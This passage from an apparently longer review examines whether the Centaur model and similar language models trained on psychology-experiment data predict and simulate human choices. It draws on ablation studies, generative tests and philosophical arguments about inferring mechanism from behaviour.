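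The comparison with specialised models gave Centaur an advantage. Modellers usually fit a learning rate and other parameters to each person, but here the specialised models used one set of values for all participants in an experiment. Centaur could use a person's earlier choices to adjust to someone who explored a lot or hardly ever switched. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out this disadvantage but kept the procedure in their own tests for consistency. In the three-machine game, the specialised model also had to use parameter values from a two-machine game. It scored 0.98, not far from the 1.10 for guessing among three options, so those values clearly transferred badly.

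The comparison with Llama is fairer because both models were given the same transcripts. Centaur did better every time, which is good evidence that training on human choices improved its predictions, including on some tasks that were not in its training data.

### Does Centaur use the task?

Centaur could predict people's choices well without relying much on the task if those choices follow regular sequences. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it outperformed specialised models in some experiments even when the transcript contained no task. In other experiments, it did poorly once they removed the earlier choices.

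In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had predicted people's behaviour best. They removed the instructions from the transcripts, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when it had only the choices.

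Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, but their results support a weaker conclusion. Centaur's predictions became significantly worse in every altered version, so it had been using some of the information they removed. Liu and Ding also expected a model that understood the task to drop to about chance once the task information was removed. But past choices alone can predict the next one well, as the results for the model that just repeats the last choice show.

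Removing the instructions also left much of the information about the task in the text. In one of the four experiments, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The remaining text describes each tree, the person's decision, and how many points planting the tree would have earned, so a careful reader could work out most of the task.

The false instruction is harder to interpret. The participants had never received it, and their transcripts showed them pressing other keys. Anyone predicting the next key might reasonably conclude that the person was ignoring the instruction. It would be clearer to give Centaur the false instruction at the start of an empty session and let it choose the keys. Most people would press J every time, so a model that simulates people should too.

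Liu and Ding measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, right or wrong, though Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that it "continued to choose the correct answers" after the change. Ding told Live Science that the aim was to distinguish performing well from performing well for the right reasons, not to deny Centaur's value. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in the study, noted that it covered only four tasks but thought it had shifted the burden of proof.

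Oh and Gobet tested the same suspicion in 27 experiments, using eight smaller models they had trained on Psych-101. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained after they removed part of the transcript. For example, a model that scores 0.20 better than guessing with the full transcript and 0.15 better with a reduced one has kept 75% of its advantage.

| What the models could read | Advantage over guessing that remained |
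|---|---|
| Full transcript | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| Real choices, with vague words such as "some points" in place of what people saw and earned | −12% |
| Choices and a list of the permitted answers | −26% |

A negative figure means the model did worse than guessing. Choice history alone was therefore not enough on average, although it was enough in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined. Removing the instructions made the model's predictions only slightly worse, as Liu and Ding had found, but removing the content of the stimuli and feedback made them much worse.

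Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials in two experiments. In one, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the trials carried no information. In the other, people chose between money now and money later, and each offer depended on their previous answer. Shuffling barely affected the trained models' predictions in the first experiment but affected them in the second, as expected of a model that uses the task's structure.

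This is strong evidence that such models use more than the sequence of choices. It is less clear how much of their accuracy comes from the content of the task. A model that only lacked information could still score at chance, so scores below chance suggest that the unfamiliar transcripts also disrupted the models' predictions. Centaur was not one of the eight models, though its training was similar. A researcher who wants to know how people would respond to new instructions still has little reason to rely on a model whose predictions hardly change when the instructions are removed.

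### Smaller models and new experiments

Training on human choices does not require a model as large as Centaur. Oh and Gobet trained 14 models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. On new participants in familiar experiments, their eight main models scored between 0.509 and 0.537, and their reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524. These scores are averages over 38 tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.44 in the earlier table. A model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the reproduction when training could adjust more of its parameters. On these experiments, training on Psych-101 affected scores roughly ten times as much as model size did.

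Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments outside the training data, where the same eight models scored between 0.788 and 1.033. All 14 trained models beat the best untrained one, Qwen3-14B, on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on the new ones. A small model may therefore be good enough to predict the choices of a new group of people playing a familiar slot-machine game, but a larger one is a better choice for an unfamiliar task. Binz and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Minitaur, their 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur.

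In their 2026 paper on post-training, the Centaur team (Binz and colleagues) introduced Psych-201, a dataset with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. It includes more kinds of experiment than Psych-101, and more studies of children and of people from different cultures. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's responses better than its base model did, with an average effect size (d) of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. This counts against the charge that Centaur merely memorised its training data, but it is evidence only about prediction. Live Science asked the team about Liu and Ding's criticisms but had received no response when it published its article.

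Psych-201 also shows that the choice of starting model matters. In the Qwen family, the loss of human-likeness from post-training grew from d = 0.02 in Qwen2 to d = 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models improved from one generation to the next. The post-trained models' first choices also matched people's less often, so greater certainty about the same answers cannot fully explain the loss. Further training on human choices made Centaur more human-like, which suggests that the problem lies in what developers currently train models to do.

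### Running without human choices

All these scores measure how well a model predicts a real person's choices from their earlier ones. A researcher who wants to try out an experiment before recruiting anyone has no such data, so the model must make every choice itself, responding to the results of its earlier ones. Running the model this way tests its generative performance.

Binz and colleagues ran Centaur this way in three tasks. In the two-step task, its simulated players varied much as people do. Some returned to a spaceship that had just led to treasure, some considered where each ship usually flew, and others mixed the two strategies. In a game about predicting other players' choices, Centaur was right 64% of the time about human players but only 35% of the time about artificial ones, which people had also found harder to predict.

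The third was the horizon task, the slot-machine game in which people explore more when they have six free choices than when they have one. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and the team reported a similar level of deliberate exploration. The team treated averages within 3 points as equivalent. That margin is about as large as the standard deviation among people (2.9), so the test could have missed a fairly large difference.

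Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on the same game and got a different result. It predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, though the test set had only six people. When it played alone, having more choices left did not make it explore more, and its choices didn't improve over the six plays, whereas people's did. The two teams measured different things, and both could be right if Centaur explores about as much as people overall without adjusting to the number of choices left. Because the game was designed to measure that adjustment, Namazova and colleagues' result is more relevant to anyone who wants a simulated participant.

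Centaur and Llama were also tested on the game in which two machines swap their payout rates after 50 plays. Centaur's predictions were better than Llama's, but when the models played on their own, Centaur adapted less after the swap and Llama came closer to the expected pattern. In some runs Centaur never changed machines, and in others it appeared to choose at random.

Namazova and colleagues generated the benchmark for this game from a Rescorla–Wagner model with a learning rate of 0.5 and an inverse temperature of 2.5, rather than using human data. The result therefore shows that Centaur differed from an artificial learner, and the size of the difference is weak evidence of how far Centaur is from people. Some runs never responded to the swap, which is still a bad sign because earlier research has found that people and animals usually switch within several trials.

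The last test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Players match cards by colour, shape or number and have to work out the current rule from feedback. The rule changes without warning. People sometimes stick to an old rule or abandon a correct one, but Centaur made both mistakes much more often. It was also worse than a specialised model at predicting people's choices. That model had an advantage, since the researchers had fitted it to data from 80% of the 375 students in the dataset. But Centaur's makers say that it works for any experiment that can be described in natural language, so its errors on an unfamiliar task still count against that claim.

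Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people commonly remember about seven, according to a news story from *Science* that Kritik Bakis republished as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). Centaur could also be prompted to give reaction times of 1 millisecond. The digits may have stayed visible in Centaur's input, as the letters did in the text version of the 2-back task, so the result is probably weak evidence about its memory. It is still a serious problem for using Centaur as a simulated participant, because a psychologist who relied on it to decide how long a list to show people would choose one too long for them to remember.

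Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist outside the team, was more impressed. He told The New York Times, in *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, that Centaur was the first model to do all these kinds of task "just like a human subject". The later tests contradict this for at least card sorting and digit memory, and make it doubtful for the horizon task. Centaur may still be useful for a first look at an experiment. A careful user would first run it alone on a similar experiment with a known result, to check that it reproduces the effect that experiment was designed to measure.

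### Individual choices and average results

A 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar and colleagues is about predicting the average result of a social experiment, which is a different task from predicting a person's next choice. Suppose a charity sends two versions of a letter, and 50% of people donate after reading one and 55% after reading the other. A model that forecasts a five-point difference is right about the effect of the letters, even if it can't predict which people will donate. Another model might correctly predict most people's choices from their past donations alone. The first would be more useful for choosing a letter, although the second would have the better negative log-likelihood.

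Success at one task is therefore weak evidence of success at the other. To test forecasts of average results, an evaluator would compare predicted and observed effects across many experiments, preferably ones whose results were unpublished when the model was trained. The evaluator should check each effect's size as well as its direction, because the models Ye and colleagues tested usually got only the direction right.

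A similar gap between groups and individuals appears when prompts describe the participants. Researchers often include a person's age, gender or nationality to make a model answer as that person would. Earlier studies found that this can produce human-like answers for a population. In Psych-201, however, such details hardly changed how well models predicted individuals, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02, even in experiments where behaviour is known to change with age. The transcripts already included the person's earlier choices, which may have made the details redundant. They might still help when a model has to simulate somebody without those choices.

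### What Centaur can explain

Bowers and colleagues think psychologists would learn nothing about how people choose even from a model that imitated people perfectly. They also object that Centaur's developers did not test it on the effects that distinguish psychological theories, and that it lacks basic human limits, such as a small short-term memory. They still value Psych-101 as a resource for training and testing other models.

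*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* tries to measure the difference between Centaur and the mind by scoring Centaur's cognitive plausibility from 0 to 1. Half of the score depends on whether the model has the mechanisms that psychological theories describe, a quarter on its range of abilities, and a quarter on how well its behaviour matches people's. For the two-step task, Centaur scored 0.17 for mechanisms, 0.37 for range and 0.96 for behaviour, which gives 0.42 overall.

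The low score for mechanisms is based on four requirements. A model should learn a little from each result, plan using its knowledge of where each spaceship usually goes, keep information in memory, and have limited memory capacity. Centaur got credit only for keeping information. It failed the learning requirement because its parameters stay fixed while it plays, although its predictions can still change as new results appear in the transcript. It failed the planning requirement because its design includes no explicit planning step, but the researchers did not look for planning in its internal activity. The 0.42 therefore mostly reflects judgements about Centaur's design. Changing the scoring weights by 30% moves it between 0.32 and 0.51.

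The same paper tests whether a model needs training on human choices to predict people this well. The researchers gave five general-purpose language models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, a file with an example of how rewards are distributed in the two-step task. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on 300 human decisions (lower is better), close to Centaur's published 0.51 and better than the specialised model's 0.61.

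This result is much weaker than it looks. The models seem to have relied on information that participants didn't have, because people choose before they learn the reward. When the researchers removed information about the current trial's reward from the file, Llama 4 Maverick's score worsened to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, almost the same as guessing (0.693). The researchers also had to estimate these models' probabilities by asking each question 150 times, while Centaur's came directly from the model, so they accept that the scores are not strictly comparable.

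Centaur's makers propose a more modest role for it in explaining behaviour. Their example is an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each one positively. The team asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in words, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Written as a cognitive model, this rule fitted the choices better than the three models in the original study, but its AIC was 181.7, far worse than Centaur's 72.5.

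The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the new rule predicted badly. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The team therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two scores. One counts every positive rating as 1, and the other counts them as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from the most to the least reliable expert.

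Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the second and third like product B. The strict rule favours B, by two ratings to one. If the reliability score has 90% of the weight, A gets 1 point and B gets 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.875, so the new rule favours A. If the fourth expert also likes B, B's score rises to about 1.09 and the new rule favours B. Under the new rule, people can thus give most weight to the best expert but still choose the other product when enough other experts like it.

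The revised rule had an AIC of 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, and anyone can read and test it. But the evidence for it is weak, because the dataset had fewer than 100 participants and the team used only the held-out tenth. They also revised the rule after looking at some of the choices they used to score it, so it needs a test on new participants.

Here Centaur showed which choices were predictable, and the researchers themselves worked out what the existing rule had missed. Other methods may be able to do this without a model like Centaur. Oh and Gobet describe GeCCo, a 2025 system in which a language model writes cognitive models as short programs. Without any training on human choices, it produced readable models that predicted people as well as or better than both Centaur and the best hand-built models.

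## What a behavioural match does and does not show

The dispute over Centaur is partly about how much good predictions can reveal about how people choose, and the same question arises for any human-likeness score. A match in behaviour is evidence about the process behind it, but the evidence is weaker the more easily a system that works differently could have produced the same match.

### The direction of the inference

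*On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) examines how researchers argue from neural networks to the human brain. Researchers often start from the premise that if a model's output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what people do. They then report a correlation and conclude that their model does what people do.

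A network can match human data on one set of pictures without recognising pictures the way people do. Some image networks respond to ordinary photographs much as people do, yet label a panda "gibbon" after changes to the picture that people can't see.

The reverse premise is much more plausible. If a model works as people do, its output will correlate with theirs. But the correlation doesn't prove that the model works as people do, and inferring that it does is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Similarly, a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because a cleaning lorry may have passed.

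Guest and Martin compare two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and show the same time. One runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Either clock is good for telling the time, but taking the digital one apart would teach you nothing about the springs and cogs in the other. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

A mismatch with human behaviour can be more decisive than a match. If a system that worked as people do would match them under the conditions of the test, one clear mismatch shows that the tested system does not work as people do. Guest and Martin complain that researchers often instead treat a match as a sign that the network works like the brain, and a mismatch as a sign that it needs more training or an extra component.

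The argument so far concerns proof, but scientists usually have to rely on evidence. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a model is as likely as not to use the human procedure, and a system that used it would show a certain pattern of errors 90% of the time. If systems that don't use it would show the pattern 60% of the time, finding the pattern raises the probability that the model uses the human procedure only from 50% to 60%. If they would show it 5% of the time, the probability rises to about 95%. Guest and Martin accept that correlations help researchers test and improve a model, as long as the researchers state the direction of the inference.

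### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation without thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line.

The judge could not distinguish this machine from a person, but it only looks up its replies. Block concluded that it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies belonged to its programmers. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on how the system produces it, so no purely behavioural test of fixed length can guarantee that a system is intelligent.

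Nobody could build the machine, because even if the judge had only ten possible remarks at each of 100 turns, the table would have to cover 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that the machine only had to be possible in principle. That is enough for his argument about what intelligence is, but not to show that behaviour is poor evidence in practice. A real system that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge chooses can't be relying on a complete table, so the conversation is evidence about its mechanism.

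A system could pass a benchmark of 1,000 published questions by looking up stored answers, because the table would be small. Evaluators can rule this out by drawing new items from a very large set of possibilities, but a short rule might still happen to work on every item, so they also need control conditions.

### From theory to data

In a 2021 paper on theory building, Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin described a series of steps that modellers follow, often without noticing. A theory is a general account of how some ability works. A specification makes the theory precise, for instance as equations, and an implementation is a program that follows the specification. Running the program gives predictions to compare with data. If the predictions don't match the data, the modeller goes back through the steps to find out which one was wrong.

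Their example is whether two 12-inch pizzas contain more food than one 18-inch pizza. The single pizza contains more, at about 254 square inches against 226, but many people think the two pizzas do because two is more than one. Writing down the formula for the area of a circle reveals the error and exposes an assumption that people may not have known they were making.

The bakery items from the discussion of task design show how the path works in an evaluation. The theory might be that people infer a stronger preference when someone makes an avoidable effort. The specification would then be to compare the options open to Ana and find the preferences that would explain her choice. If the nearby bakery was closed, she had only one option, so the answer should be "can't tell".

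If people answer "the artisan's" even when the nearby bakery is closed, the specification is wrong about people, and perhaps the theory is too. If people answer "can't tell" but the modeller's program outputs "the artisan's", the program probably contains a mistake. If the program matches people but a language model gives a different answer, that is evidence against the claim that the language model follows this specification. It isn't evidence against the theory of how people infer preferences, because nobody built the language model from that theory.

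An evaluator who skipped the theory would know only that the language model's score had fallen. The model might be unable to infer preferences, might ignore the word "closed", or might take the question to be about where Ana went. The evaluator couldn't say what the failure refuted, because they had never stated what the model was supposed to be doing.

### The intractability argument

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) take a stronger position in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They think computation can help explain the mind, but they reject "makeism", the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it. They also deny that AI systems are theories of cognition. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* repeats the complaint that AI researchers have a history of confusing the systems they build with theories of the mind, or even with minds.

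A system could behave exactly like a person and still not be a theory of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* cites a 1945 joke by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that the best material model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. A second cat would match the first very well, but a zoologist would still have to work out how cats digest food.

Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that nobody can build a human-like system in any practical amount of time by training it on data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can sample as many pairs of situations and human behaviours as she likes. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves in a roughly human way. The conditions are generous:

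- The data contain no errors and no sampling bias.
- She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- A suitable program is guaranteed to exist.
- She needs to succeed only some of the time, and her program has to be only slightly better than chance.

In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n zeros and ones, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. The program A must satisfy:

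probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ (size of B_s / size of B) + ε(n)

The margin ε(n) can shrink as the situation length n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose there are four possible behaviours and people would show only one of them. Chance is 25%, so with n = 100 and a margin of 1/n, the program needs to be right 26% of the time.

The theorem is that this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. This holds under standard assumptions that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Exponential growth far outpaces growth by a fixed power when inputs are long. With n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰.

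The proof uses another problem that computer scientists know to be intractable. A solver receives examples, each a string with a yes or no label, and must decide whether some small program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver is guaranteed that one of these is true.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it several times on the examples and test the resulting programs on new ones. If a perfect program existed, at least one run would very probably beat chance. If no run did, the solver could conclude that no good program existed. The fast method would solve a problem that has no fast solution, so the method can't exist.

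Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is at best a "decoy", which will differ from people in a vast number of situations even if it looks human in casual tests. They apply this to the whole mind and to broad abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They treat chess differently, because it has a fixed board and rules.

### Replies to the theorem

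The main published reply to the proof is the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The proof needs a learning method that works for any process a computer can sample from efficiently. But human behaviour has structure that an arbitrary process may lack. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for example, and photographs of natural scenes have regular structure. Guerzhoy points out that a method could learn human behaviour quickly and still fail on artificial examples designed to be unlearnable.

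He shows the problem by applying the same proof to image recognition. The mathematics does not refer to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, and prove that learning them is intractable too. Yet networks have been learning those labels since 2012. The proof would apply equally well to the trivial task of sorting pictures into bright and dark ones.

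In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that van Rooij and colleagues proved that every fast learning method fails on some examples, which is different from their headline claim. The result concerns the worst case, and human behaviour may be much easier to learn than that. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum difficulty for the real task, because although Dr. Ingenia's clean data make her problem easier than a real engineer's, the requirement that her method work on any examples may make it harder.

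One could try to repair the proof by finding a human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People with pen and paper can carry out many algorithms, perhaps including ones designed to hide the link between input and output, as in cryptography. Guerzhoy replies that the data might include the written steps, which would make learning easier, and that a proof based on deliberately hidden steps would be of little interest. He claims only that nobody has proved human-like AI impossible, and doesn't claim to have shown that it is possible.

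This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about human behaviour. The theorem is even less relevant to the limited claims that most evaluators make. It describes what happens as situations grow without limit, so evaluators can't use it to find the length at which a particular benchmark becomes too hard. It also counts a system as successful if it behaves as some person might, so a system that always gave the most popular answer would pass, although it would lack the variation that a benchmark of human-likeness measures.

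Van Rooij and colleagues also argue against building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly model each ability and then quickly combine the models, they would have a fast way to build the whole mind, which would contradict the theorem. Even if one accepts the theorem, this argument shows only that engineers can't do both steps quickly, so a good model of one narrow ability could still be possible.

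Their warning about testing does not depend on the proof. They advise anyone who thinks an AI system is very human-like to suspect that the tests were too easy. The experiments in earlier sections often support this, since models that matched people on the original items differed from people on altered ones.

### The case for models that perform whole tasks

Other cognitive scientists think psychologists need models that can do what people do, starting from the same pictures or text. A theory in words can seem clear until somebody has to build a system from it. Carvalho and Lampinen describe a long dispute about tasks in which people pick the odd one out of several objects. Some researchers found that damage to the medial temporal lobe, a brain region best known for its role in memory, made people worse at this when the objects were "complex", while others found no such effect.

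Tyler Bonnen and colleagues ran the pictures from the earlier experiments through neural networks trained for vision and checked whether the odd object stood out in the networks' internal representations. People needed the medial temporal lobe to do the task only when the odd object didn't stand out. It stood out in some of the sets that researchers had called complex, but not in others. The two camps had disagreed because nobody had defined complexity precisely enough.

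The networks were useful here because they could process the pictures, which a verbal theory or a small set of equations could not. They also predicted the effects of brain damage, which nobody had trained them to do. This is good evidence that they capture something about which objects the visual system can tell apart without help from memory, but it doesn't show that they see as people do.

Building a model can also reveal problems that a theory has overlooked. Carvalho and his colleagues built an agent that rehearses detours in advance, as people seem to. A standard learning rule made the agent overvalue actions it should not have taken, so they had to add a way to prevent this. The brain may have to solve the same problem, which gives researchers something new to look for.

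The argument for using many tasks is that each one rules out some mechanisms. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call a version of this the contravariance principle: the more demands a system has to meet, the fewer ways there are to meet them all. If half of all rival mechanisms would pass any given test, and passing one test made a mechanism no more likely to pass another, only about one rival in 1,000 would pass ten tests. On this view, multiple realizability is a serious problem for one simple task but a much smaller one for a large and varied set.

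The calculation fails if the tests are too similar. If all ten are versions of one task, the half that passed the first will pass the rest. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) makes this objection to models such as Centaur, arguing that a model is general only if it does well on tasks with different structures, and that changing the settings of one task does not create a new one. For example, a slot-machine game with four machines adds little to one with three. Centaur's training data include memory experiments as well as gambling, so the objection would be too strong if it meant that the data contain only one kind of task. But many of the experiments share a task, so their number exaggerates their variety.

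Roberts and Pashler's objection to flexible theories also applies to models that pass many tests. Guest and Martin quote the psychologist Dominic Massaro, who warned in 1988 that a single neural network could reproduce results that implied mutually exclusive psychological processes. Carvalho and Lampinen partly agree. They want models based on a theory, and they see networks trained to reproduce experimental data mainly as a possible aid to designing experiments.

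Some uses don't require knowledge of the mechanism. *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) describes reliabilism, the view that a good record of predictions can justify using a model that nobody understands. This is reasonable for a company choosing between two advertisements if the model has forecast similar comparisons well. The record is weaker support for forecasts about a new kind of product, because a company that doesn't know how the model works can't tell which differences from past cases matter.

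### Evidence about the mechanism

Evaluators who want to claim more than a match can look for results that would be unlikely if the system worked differently from people. One such result is a correct prediction about a situation that nobody used to build or adjust the model, such as the prediction about brain damage.

Shared limits are informative because there is often no reason for a capable machine to have them. Limits can also distinguish systems that otherwise behave alike. For example, a system that remembers hundreds of digits is probably not using anything like human short-term memory. But a programmer could easily make a system forget everything after the seventh digit, so sharing that limit is weak evidence of human-like memory. People also tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and they confuse letters that sound alike. A system that showed these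 patterns without training on human errors would provide much better evidence.

Evaluators can also change something that should affect only players who use a particular procedure. In the inspection game, the best account of people's choices was that they anticipate how the employer will react. Suppose the experimenter tells players that the employer drew up the inspection schedule in advance. Players who had been anticipating reactions should stop doing so, while players who repeat rewarded choices should carry on. If people and a language model both changed their choices as predicted, that would be better evidence of a shared procedure than equal scores.

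Evidence from inside a system is more direct but easy to overstate. Researchers often measure whether a network's internal activity resembles brain activity, and Centaur's developers reported that training on human choices increased this resemblance. *LAPITHS* replies that the resemblance may arise just because the person and the model are given the same materials and task. It also reports high resemblance in models without that training, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Centaur chooses as people do.

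An experiment that alters the internal activity is more convincing. For example, researchers could use two stories in which Priya leaves a parcel on a shelf and Tom moves it while she is out. She leaves it on shelf 14 in the first story and shelf 22 in the second. The researchers identify the activity that seems to represent where Priya thinks the parcel is, and copy it from the second story into the model as it processes the first. If the model uses this activity to represent Priya's belief, its answer about where she will look should change to shelf 22, but its answer about where the parcel really is should not change.

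This would show that the model tracks Priya's belief separately from the facts and uses it to predict what she will do, but not that people do the same. For many abilities, evidence about people is now harder to get than evidence about machines, because researchers can't copy a belief from one person's brain into another's and have to rely on studies of brain damage, response times and carefully chosen tasks.

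### A ladder of claims

The table arranges claims of human-likeness from weakest to strongest. An evaluator can use it to find the strongest claim that their evidence supports.

| Claim | Evidence required | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same averages | Mean answers with a high correlation and small errors, compared with the reliability ceiling | The spread of answers |
| Same distributions | The system's own repeated answers, not its forecasts, vary as people's do on each item | Which items it gets wrong, and how answers to different items fit together |
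| Same errors | Error consistency close to that between people, at similar accuracy, and the same kinds of wrong answer | What happens when the task changes |
| Same responses to change | Similar shifts across conditions that separate named rivals, including conditions nobody used to adjust the system | Any procedure that makes the same predictions in all those conditions |
| Same limits | Performance that breaks down at the same points and in the same way, without training to copy this | The cause of the limits |
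| Same process | A written procedure that beats its rivals for both people and the system, internal changes that have the effects it predicts, and independent evidence about people | The physical parts that carry out the process |

A system can reach a higher rung without reaching the ones below it. A model might reason about beliefs as people do but misread many pictures, and so fail to match people's average answers. A low score on the first rung therefore doesn't rule out a shared process, but anyone who claims one would have to show that the model matches people when clear descriptions replace the pictures.

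The chess program Maia's success at predicting players' blunders is evidence for the third rung. But Maia learned from human games, so it could have learned which moves people tend to play in which positions without learning how they choose them. To claim that Maia and people share a process, researchers would first have to say what players do, for instance that they consider a few promising moves and look two or three steps ahead. They could then construct positions in which a player who searched this way would make a different mistake from one who relied on familiar patterns, and see which mistake people and Maia each make.
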